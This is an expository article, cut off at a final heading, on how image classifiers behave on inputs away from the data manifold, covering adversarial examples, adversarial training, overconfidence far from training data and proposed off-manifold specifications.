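# What a classifier should do away from its training data, and whether specifying it improves robustness and generalisation

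## The data manifold and the space around it

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier might take a small photograph and return "cat", "truck" or "airplane". Engineers build one by feeding a neural network many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until it labels them correctly. They then test its generalisation, meaning its accuracy on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Nearly all possible inputs are ones this distribution never produces, and neither training nor testing involves them. This leaves open what a classifier should output on such inputs, and whether specifying that output would make it more robust or more accurate.

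### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube called pixel space. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, is a point in this cube. Images from ImageNet, a much larger collection, are usually used at 224 by 224 pixels, so their pixel space has 150,528 dimensions.

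A point picked at random from such a cube looks like television static. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to assign a probability to every greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels. They estimated that roughly 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible images are of the sort found in ImageNet, which is about one in 10^4,680.

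### The manifold hypothesis

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images are not only rare but also lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart that looks flat from close up. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, acknowledge that the hypothesis is controversial and relay two observations in its favour. Every natural image has close neighbours, reached by small changes in brightness or contrast, and random pixels hardly ever form a picture.

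The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move within it. Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. Doubling the radius of a ball includes about twice as many data points if they lie on a curve and about four times as many if they lie on a surface, so the dimension can be calculated from the rate of growth. They got 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they counted. As a check, they ran the method on artificial dog pictures from a generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

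The surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. North and east are tangent directions, which run along the surface, and straight up is a normal direction, which leads off it at right angles. Turning a cat's head slightly or dimming the lamp moves a photograph of the cat roughly in a tangent direction, while adding a faint speckle that no scene or camera would produce moves it mostly in a normal direction. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the input space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. It is one for the Earth's surface and about 3,050 for CIFAR-10, if the manifold has about 20 dimensions. A step in a random direction from a CIFAR-10 image therefore has, on average, less than one percent of its squared length along the manifold.

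*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a separate manifold and the data manifold as the union of these. It surrounds the data manifold with a tube, which contains every point within a small distance ε of the manifold. The manifold has few dimensions, but the tube has as many as the input space, so a classifier can be right at every point of the manifold and still be wrong in most of the tube.

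### Nobody has the exact manifold

The manifold of photographs isn't known, although the discussion so far treats it as if it were. Even its dimension is uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tests eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1 from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Seven of the estimates were between about 8 and 15, and the eighth was 85. On 698 images of a sculpted face, where only the light and two camera angles vary, the dimension should be three, but the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 25.7.

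The assumption of a single smooth surface is also doubtful. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that images lie on several separate manifolds of different dimensions. One can probably morph any handwritten 2 into any other through shapes that are all 2s, whereas morphing a 2 into an 8 produces shapes that are neither. Their test used the fact that a single continuous image generator cannot leave gaps between classes. With the same total computing budget, separate generators for each class produced better images than a single generator on four of five datasets, though one of those four differences was within the error bars.

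Guth and colleagues find that, in their model, the dimension around an image depends on the image and on the scale of measurement. The neighbourhood of an image is low-dimensional if it shows a small object on a plain background, but nearly full-dimensional, even at fairly large scales, if it is full of dense texture. It is unclear what it would mean to take a small step off the manifold from such a textured image.

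Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, also point out that different lenses corrupt images differently and that compression adds artefacts, so a slightly degraded photograph may be a natural one. Researchers therefore use an approximation of the manifold to judge whether an image is off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used a learned generator, which turns a short code into an image, and also a flat patch fitted through an image's 50 nearest neighbours. To get an exact answer, they used synthetic data, made by a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Kindermans and Staats also built a synthetic set, called Squiggles, in which the task is to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself and a program can compute the true label. Whether an image is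 off the manifold has an exact answer in synthetic sets like these, but for photographs the answer depends on the approximation, which can be poor.

### What training measures

For an input $x$, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest, 0.67, is the confidence. Since the probabilities must add up to one, a network with ten classes cannot output "nothing". Its least committed answer is 10% for each class.

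The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. It is 0.4 when the correct class has probability 0.67, and 4.6 when that probability is 0.01. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the expected loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, and in practice the expectation is an average over the training set. Two networks that agree on all the training images therefore have exactly the same loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. Training also changes the outputs away from the training images, because the same parameters determine the output at every input, but the loss doesn't depend on those outputs. For some networks, there is a proof that training doesn't determine how the network behaves in directions normal to the data manifold. *Intriguing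 properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) interprets the softmax output as the distribution of the label given the input. Away from the data, there are no labelled inputs for that distribution to match, but the output still has the form of a probability distribution.

### Adversarial examples

The same work by Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits barely readable still left half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large caused all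 of them to be misclassified.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes a simple explanation for why such small changes can have large effects. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with $n$, so it can be large in an image with thousands of pixels even though no pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$. The paper compares the resulting classifiers to a "Potemkin village", convincing on natural inputs but a façade on improbable ones.

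The standard attack today is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those that change no coordinate by more than ε. The attack computes how the loss changes with each pixel, nudges every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which brings the result back within the allowed distance of the original $x$. Repeat this a few dozen times. The attack could in principle get stuck at a weak solution, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses fell in a narrow band without outliers, and they concluded that an attacker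 who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a fixed distance. On CIFAR-10 the common limit is 8/255 per coordinate, or eight of 255 brightness steps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that any measured value is an upper bound, because someone may later find a stronger attack. One ordinary network in their study classified 94.78% of clean images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

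Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the objective as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation of each example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to classify that perturbed input correctly. The perturbed input $x+\delta$ keeps the original label $y$, and nobody labels it afresh. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points. Adversarial training is therefore already an off-manifold specification, even though no manifold appears in its formula.

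### When the altered image is itself natural

These definitions limit how far the input moves, and nothing in them settles whether the result could be a natural image. For the case where it could, Stutz and colleagues give a separate definition. Let $p$ be the true data distribution and $x$ an image with label $y$. An on-manifold adversarial example is an altered version $\tilde{x}$, still on the manifold, such that

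$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

with $f(\tilde{x})$ standing for the label the classifier picks. The second condition keeps the true label unchanged. Bend a handwritten 5 far enough and it becomes a 6. A classifier that then answers "6" is right, and without this condition it would count as fooled.

Stutz and colleagues find such examples by converting an image to its code $z$, then choosing the small change $\zeta$ to the code that most raises the classifier's loss on the image generated from the altered code. They train a separate generator for each class so that the label should stay the same. A person might have made the resulting changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Some of the letters come out misshapen because a learned generator only approximates the manifold.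 Kindermans and Staats could avoid the problem on Squiggles by recomputing the true label after each attack, and they found that larger changes to the code flipped the true label more often.

### Near and far

Inputs off the manifold pose two quite different problems. An off-manifold input is near if a person would see no difference between it and a natural input. A photograph of a cat with an invisible perturbation still shows a cat, so there is little doubt about the right label. The danger is that someone can change the classifier's answer without anyone noticing. Stutz and colleagues measured ordinary adversarial examples and found that most are near the manifold in this sense.

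An input is far from the training data if it is noise or a different kind of thing, such as a chest X-ray given to a classifier of pets. None of the classifier's labels is correct for such an input, and the danger is that the classifier will assign one confidently. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, have in mind self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, where a low-confidence prediction could trigger a check by another sensor or a human doctor but a high-confidence one would not.

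They also proved that high confidence is to be expected far from the training data in ReLU networks, a common type whose units output the larger of zero and their input. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A straight line going outward eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each class score changes at a constant rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows steadily, and the softmax drives that class's probability towards 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes within a region. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the same mechanism and adds that the network performs the same operation off the data as on it, which is why its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

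Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem requires an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But networks also make confident predictions on meaningless inputs within that range. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network gave "cat" a probability above 90%. The resulting images still look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with high confidence.

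Some inputs fit neither description. A half-and-half blend of a cat photograph and a truck photograph is visibly altered, and it isn't meaningless either.

### Five answers

One option for a classifier's output off the manifold is to leave it to training and accept whatever the architecture and the ordinary loss produce. Another is to keep the label of the nearest data, so that everything close to a cat counts as a cat. The classifier could instead become less confident as inputs move away from the data, until it gives all classes equal probability or abstains, which means declining to name a class. It could interpolate, giving a blend of two images a matching blend of their labels. Or it could use a model of the data to estimate how likely the input is under each class, then apply Bayes' rule.

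All of these except the first are off-manifold specifications, which explicitly define the desired output for off-manifold inputs through a loss, a label or an architecture. They can require different outputs for the same input. For example, given a cat photograph with a hidden perturbation, the classifier should answer "cat" confidently under the nearest-label rule, but less confidently under a rule that lowers confidence with distance from the manifold. How much less depends on how fast confidence is supposed to fall.

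## Leaving off-manifold behaviour to ordinary training

The default is to specify nothing and leave off-manifold behaviour to training, which is more defensible than it may sound. Many different networks fit the training images equally well, but training reaches some of them far more readily than others because it starts from weights of a certain size and changes them in small steps. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. It helps explain why large networks label new photographs correctly, and it might also produce sensible outputs off the manifold, although it doesn't in the simplest possible case.

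### A weight that never moves

Take a classifier with two inputs and the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. It answers "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Suppose that $x_2 = 0$ in all the data, so the manifold is the horizontal axis and $x_2$ is the normal direction. With $y = 1$ for cats and $y = -1$ for trucks, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, and its derivatives are

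$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{-y\,x_1}{1+e^{ys}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = \frac{-y\,x_2}{1+e^{ys}}$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. For $w_2$, this derivative contains the factor $x_2$, which is zero for every training example, so $w_2$ keeps its random starting value.

Suppose $w_2$ started at 5 and training ends with $w_1 = 2$. The point (1, 0) has a score of 2, so the classifier labels it a cat. Along the data line, the boundary is a distance of 1 away, at the origin, but the shortest route to it has length $2/\sqrt{2^2+5^2} \approx 0.37$ and points mostly away from the line. Test data from the same distribution also have $x_2 = 0$, so the classifier generalises exactly as well with $w_2 = 5$ as with $w_2 = 0$.

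A starting weight of 5 is unrealistically large, but small weights add up in high dimensions. If each of 3,000 normal coordinates has a leftover weight of 0.1, the combined length of these weights is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3000} \approx 5.5$, and the distance to the boundary falls to 0.34.

Longer training helps, but slowly. The loss keeps falling as $w_1$ grows, and at $w_1 = 10$ the distance has risen to 0.89. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct training labels. If the data sit at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$ and $w_1$ starts at zero, reaching 10 takes over two thousand times as many steps as reaching 2.

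### The same effect in a ReLU network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the class. The data lie in a linear subspace of codimension $\ell$ in a $d$-dimensional input space. The hidden weights $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, a standard choice, and the output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to $w_i$. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so training never changes the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to it.

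These leftover parts make the score steep in normal directions. At any point of the data subspace, the normal part of the gradient has length at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units that are active, meaning that their input isn't negative. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random starting weights. If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are normal, the bound is about 0.5. Melamed and colleagues compare this slope with the size of the score. Training practically stops once the least confident examples are correct by a modest amount, which grows no faster than a power of $\log d$, while the length of an image vector grows like $\sqrt{d}$. In high dimensions, a normal step that is tiny compared with the image should therefore be enough to cancel the score. They call this estimate rough, because a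 slope measured at one point needn't continue along the whole step.

A second theorem removes the doubt by constructing the perturbation. For an input with a positive score, its direction is the sum of the normal parts of the weights of all hidden units with a negative output weight, minus the same sum for units with a positive one. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a step in this direction raises the input of every negative unit and lowers that of every positive unit. The score falls until the label flips. The direction doesn't depend on the image, so the same pattern, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on every point of the subspace, though the strength required differs.

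The second theorem has a demanding condition, $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a codimension of 3,050, the theorem covers networks with at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a technical limitation of their proof, and the bound on the gradient doesn't depend on it.

They propose two remedies that shrink the leftover weights. One is to start with smaller weights. If their variance is about $1/d^2$ instead of $1/d$, the normal gradient is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a perturbation has to be about as large as the image. The other is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss. With step size $\eta$, the penalty multiplies every weight by $(1-\eta\lambda)$ at each step. Training on the data keeps restoring the useful weights but not the leftover ones. In the two-input example with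 $\eta\lambda = 0.001$, the weight of 5 falls to 1.8 after 1,000 steps and to 0.03 after 5,000.

In their main test of smaller starting weights, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions and on random points from a sphere that occupied 28 of 784 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors and attacked 200 points each time. With smaller starting weights, attacks needed larger perturbations if they were unrestricted or restricted to directions at right angles to the data. The change made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace, as the theory predicts.

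Neither remedy specifies the output at any point, so both still count as ordinary training. Many image classifiers already get some L2 regularisation and remain easy to attack, so leftover starting weights probably don't fully explain the vulnerability on photographs. Photographs also don't fit the theorem's assumptions. Melamed and colleagues found that a flat subspace of 98 dimensions captures 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and one of 216 dimensions captures 95%, with the small remainder spread over the other dimensions. A curved manifold can also bend through many dimensions, so that a normal direction at one image is a tangent direction at another, and training then affects weights that it would leave alone if the manifold were flat. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

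*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also studies two-layer ReLU networks, and proves that the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space does not harm generalisation but makes the network more vulnerable to attacks that leave the data space.

### What correct outputs on the manifold leave open

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues that applies to curved manifolds. The theorem concerns a smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space. For any choice of slopes in the normal directions at each point of the manifold, subject to a technical condition, there is a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold and has exactly those slopes. Adding this function to a classifier's scores leaves them unchanged on the manifold but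 can change their normal gradients there to almost anything.

The unit circle is an easy example. The function

$$r(x) = \tfrac{c}{2}\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1)$$

is zero at every point of the circle, and its slope in the outward direction is $c$. A classifier of points on the circle has the same training loss and the same test accuracy whether someone adds this function with $c = 0$ or with $c = 1{,}000$. In the second case, a step outward of one hundredth changes the score by about 10.

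The theorem is about which functions exist, and training might never produce the bad ones. Mackey and colleagues stress this, and their own measurements suggest that normal gradients in trained networks are far from arbitrary. They studied hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next, in three language models. These too appear to occupy a low-dimensional manifold. An existing tool, the J-lens, averages how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's final layer, and researchers use the result to read off which words the state is leading towards. Mackey and colleagues split this average into a tangent part and a normal part. They expected the tangent part to carry most of the information, but much of it came from the normal part, partly because tangent contributions in the middle and late layers tend to cancel out when averaged. Mackey and colleagues also suggest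 that training favours simple functions, whose behaviour off the manifold reflects their behaviour on it.

This partly supports leaving off-manifold behaviour to ordinary training, though it applies to pixels only by analogy. It also doesn't imply robustness, since a gradient can be informative about the right answer and still be steep enough for an attacker to exploit.

### Directions in which the data barely vary

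In the two-input example, the data didn't vary at all in the normal direction. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "off-manifold" differently, for directions in which the data vary a little, but much less than in others. Features in these directions contain subtle but real information about the class, whereas a step in a strictly normal direction leads away from the natural inputs of every class.

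They attribute adversarial vulnerability to slow convergence. Gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight, and that step has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, or the weights overshoot. For a linear classifier, the curvature grows with the square of the spread of the data. If the data have a spread of 1 along $x_1$ and 0.1 along $x_2$, then $w_2$ needs roughly 100 times as many steps to settle as $w_1$. Long before $w_2$ settles, the classifier may label almost all the training data correctly, even though its boundary still passes needlessly close to some examples. This matters little if the high-variance features separate the classes by themselves, but otherwise robustness depends on the low-variance features, which training learns last.

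Second-order methods divide each step by an estimate of the local curvature, so all the weights settle at a similar pace. Haldar and colleagues analysed the mechanism mathematically for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. They then trained image classifiers without adversarial training and found that either much longer training or a second-order method improved robustness significantly. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network for each batch of training images, suppressed the gains. They link this to its known bias towards boundaries with similar margins for all examples over boundaries that maximise the smallest margin.

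These gains need testing with strong attacks. Very long training drives the loss towards zero and shrinks the gradients that an attack follows, so a weak attack may fail on a network that a stronger one would fool. The remedy also doesn't work in directions where the data has no variance. Both the gradient and the curvature are zero in those directions, so a second-order method can't change the weights there. Only something like L2 regularisation or a smaller starting weight makes a difference.

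### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe the shape of the decision boundary that training produces, which is the surface where a classifier switches from one label to another. In their view, this boundary has nearly as many dimensions as the input space, and most of them have nothing to do with the data. They therefore think it is misleading to use the common picture of a wall between a cluster of cats and a cluster of trucks, in which adversarial examples are made by pushing a cat towards the trucks.

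In their demonstration, the data lie on a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with red and blue clusters alternating like the squares of a chessboard. The trained network's boundary was a nearly horizontal surface close to the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

The explanation divides training into two phases. An untrained network starts with a randomly placed boundary. Where the boundary runs above the sheet, the red clusters are on the wrong side, so training pushes it down there and leaves it alone at the blue clusters. Where it runs below the sheet, training pushes it up at the blue clusters. Both pushes move the boundary toward the sheet, and within a few passes through the data it follows the sheet closely almost everywhere. In the second, slower phase, training forms shallow dimples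 in the boundary so that each cluster ends up on its correct side. According to the model, the network also develops a steep gradient at right angles to the sheet, because this lets even a shallow dimple produce a confident answer.

The model explains two odd features of adversarial examples. They are close to the original image because the boundary is just above or below it. The perturbation that changes a classifier's label from cat to guacamole runs at right angles to the direction of real guacamole photographs, so it doesn't look green or mushy. A typical perturbation of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions changes each coordinate by about 0.018, up or down, which looks like faint noise. Shamir and colleagues also argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so that the shortest way across the boundary runs partly along the manifold. This would explain why attacks on robust networks produce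 images that somewhat resemble the other class.

The clearest evidence comes from cases where the boundary is visible. Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a line of points in the plane and on a flat sheet in three dimensions. In both cases, the boundary first moved close to the data and then formed dimples. They also report supporting evidence from natural images, where the manifold has to be approximated with a learned model. Adversarial examples may also have other causes, such as real but fragile evidence for a class within the image.

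The dimpled manifold model is in tension with the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, although Melamed is an author of both works. In the theorems, the steep normal gradient is left over from random initialisation, whereas in the model, training creates it. Which of these happens can depend on where the data lie. If $x_2$ is always zero, its weight gets no gradient, but if $x_2$ is always 0.5, as with the sheet at half the height of the cube, the weight gets a gradient that training can use.

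*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) reports evidence that training is the source of the vulnerability. The experimenters inserted extra pixels with known training values into the images. The trained classifier reached high accuracy and had steep gradients along these pixels. When the experimenters reset the pixels to their training values at test time, the attacks mostly stopped working, so almost all the vulnerability came from the added dimensions. The inserted pixels are artificial, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can make a network more fragile than it was with its starting weights.

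### Confidence along a ray

Ordinary training can also leave a classifier confident far from its data. The two-input classifier from the worked example gives the point (0, 2) a score of 10, or 99.995% confidence that it is a cat, even though there are no data near that point. The score comes entirely from the leftover weight.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues, that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% along almost every outward line, rests on a short calculation. The regions in which the network is linear are convex, so a line that leaves one can't come back to it, which is why it ends up in one region for good. There, the score of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$, which lies $\alpha$ times as far from the origin as $x$, is

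$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ contains the slopes and $a_k$ is a constant. Putting this into the softmax gives

$$p(k \mid \alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_j)}}$$

If $k$ is the class whose score grows fastest along the line, every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ increases, and the probability tends to 1. For example, if the scores grow by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of distance and all the constants are zero, confidence is 67% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the fastest growth. If no two classes have identical slopes, these directions lie in a finite number of planes, which have no volume.

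Adjusting the outputs after training doesn't help. A common correction for overconfidence divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, but confidence still rises, only farther from the training data. A confidence threshold fails too, because the inputs it should reject get the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues' remedy changes the training loss, so it goes beyond ordinary training.

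The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, an older type whose scores are sums of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

The theorem requires scaling an input up indefinitely, but an image's pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. If the brightest value in a photograph is 0.8, the photograph can be scaled up by a factor of only 1.25 before that value exceeds 1. We therefore need experiments to find out what a network outputs on strange images within this range.

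### Reversion to a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) that predictions often become less confident on unfamiliar inputs. They compared these predictions with what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so its optimal constant solution is 10% for each.

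They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions, including noisy and blurred photographs, drawings of objects that the network had been trained to recognise in photographs, and medical images from another country. To measure the shift, they trained a simple model to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the constant. This held for image and text networks and for three losses. One of those losses trains a network to predict a number and its margin of error. The predicted margin grew on shifted inputs, consistent with the constant solution, so the outputs weren't simply shrinking towards zero.

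The Amazon reviews dataset is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would favour unconfident predictions anyway.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training makes each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that the training images use. The internal signal from a strange image mostly lies outside those directions, so each layer passes on less of it. By the last layers little is left, and the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. They measured this shrinking in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they also replaced the signal at a late layer with zero and found that the output was close to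 the optimal constant solution.

This default is useful only if the constant is a good answer. Equal probabilities are about as good an answer to noise as a classifier without a "none of these" class can give, but they are a failure on a pencil drawing of a dog, which a person would recognise at once. Kang and colleagues also show that the choice of loss determines the constant. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option, where a correct label earned 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, which is less than the 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the average abstains. On four datasets, such networks abstained more often as the inputs became less like the training data. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the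 correct answer in their training data.

### How both can hold

The formula $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$ fits both Hein and colleagues' theorem and Kang and colleagues' experiments, though the two seem to conflict. Kang and colleagues use inputs of ordinary size with strange content, so the slope term $v_k \cdot x$ is small for every class and the constants dominate. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and let $\alpha$ grow without limit, so the slope term eventually dominates, however small it was. Suppose that a noise image gives three classes slope terms of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, with equal constants. The classifier's confidence is 34%, barely above chance. Multiplying the image by 500 raises the confidence to 99.3%, but makes the pixel values hundreds of times larger than any real image allows.

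Reversion is also only a tendency, and Kang and colleagues found exceptions inside the normal range of pixel values. Networks that estimate age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but moved away from it, predicting higher ages, when the photographs contained scattered bright and dark pixels. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks responded to the rough texture as if it were wrinkles. When they attacked MNIST digits with a one-step gradient attack, the internal signals became stronger instead of weaker, and the predictions were further from the constant than on clean digits. This is probably because the attack searches for changes that line up with the network's weights, whereas the changes made by blur or random noise mostly don't. The same reason would also explain how Salvatore and colleagues could adjust the pixels of noise images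 so that they were confidently classified as cats. A network may therefore give suitably low confidence on most strange images and still be confidently wrong about the ones that an attacker looks for.

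## Keeping the label of the nearest data

One remedy for such attacks is to give every point off the manifold the label of the data closest to it. Let $M_k$ be the manifold of class $k$, and let $d(x, M_k)$ be the distance from $x$ to the closest point of that manifold. The classifier should then output the class with the smallest distance:

$$f(x) = \arg\min_k \, d(x, M_k)$$

In the two-input example, with cats at $x_1 = 1$ and trucks at $x_1 = -1$, this rule puts the boundary on the vertical line $x_1 = 0$, whatever the initial value of $w_2$. The cat at (1, 0) is then 1 unit from the boundary instead of 0.37, and (1, 100) still counts as a cat.

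The rule is most plausible near the data manifold. For example, the natural image closest to a faintly speckled cat photograph is probably the same photograph without the speckle. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) call the rule's boundary the decision axis. It consists of the points equally far from two or more class manifolds and no closer to any other, so it is as far as possible from the classes on either side.

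The rule requires both the manifolds and a distance. Nobody knows the manifolds exactly for photographs, and the usual distance, the difference between pixel values, may not match what people see as similar.

### Balls around the training images

Adversarial training applies the rule only close to the training images. On CIFAR-10, its objective assigns the label $y$ of a training image $x$ to every point $x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any coordinate. These points form a cube (an $\ell_\infty$ ball) with sides of 16/255, whose corners are $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.7$ from the image in straight-line distance. The objective doesn't specify labels for points outside these cubes, and it assigns conflicting labels wherever cubes from different classes overlap.

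Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical recipe. They attacked each training image with ten gradient steps of 2/255, so a training step takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Their loss, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The network is therefore trained to give the attacked image the same answer it gives the original, which is the correct label if the network classifies the original correctly.

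RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One of the attacks uses no gradients, so a network can't pass merely by having gradients that are useless to an attacker. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the leaderboard's scores for 186 adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the best of these networks has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a limit of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, whereas the best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which consists of small photographs in a hundred classes, the best network has a robust accuracy of 44.78% at the same limit and a clean accuracy of 75.13%. On ImageNet, the figures are 62.12% and 78.80%, but the limit is only 4/255. The newest entry dates from 2024, so there may be higher scores elsewhere.

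### How far scale goes

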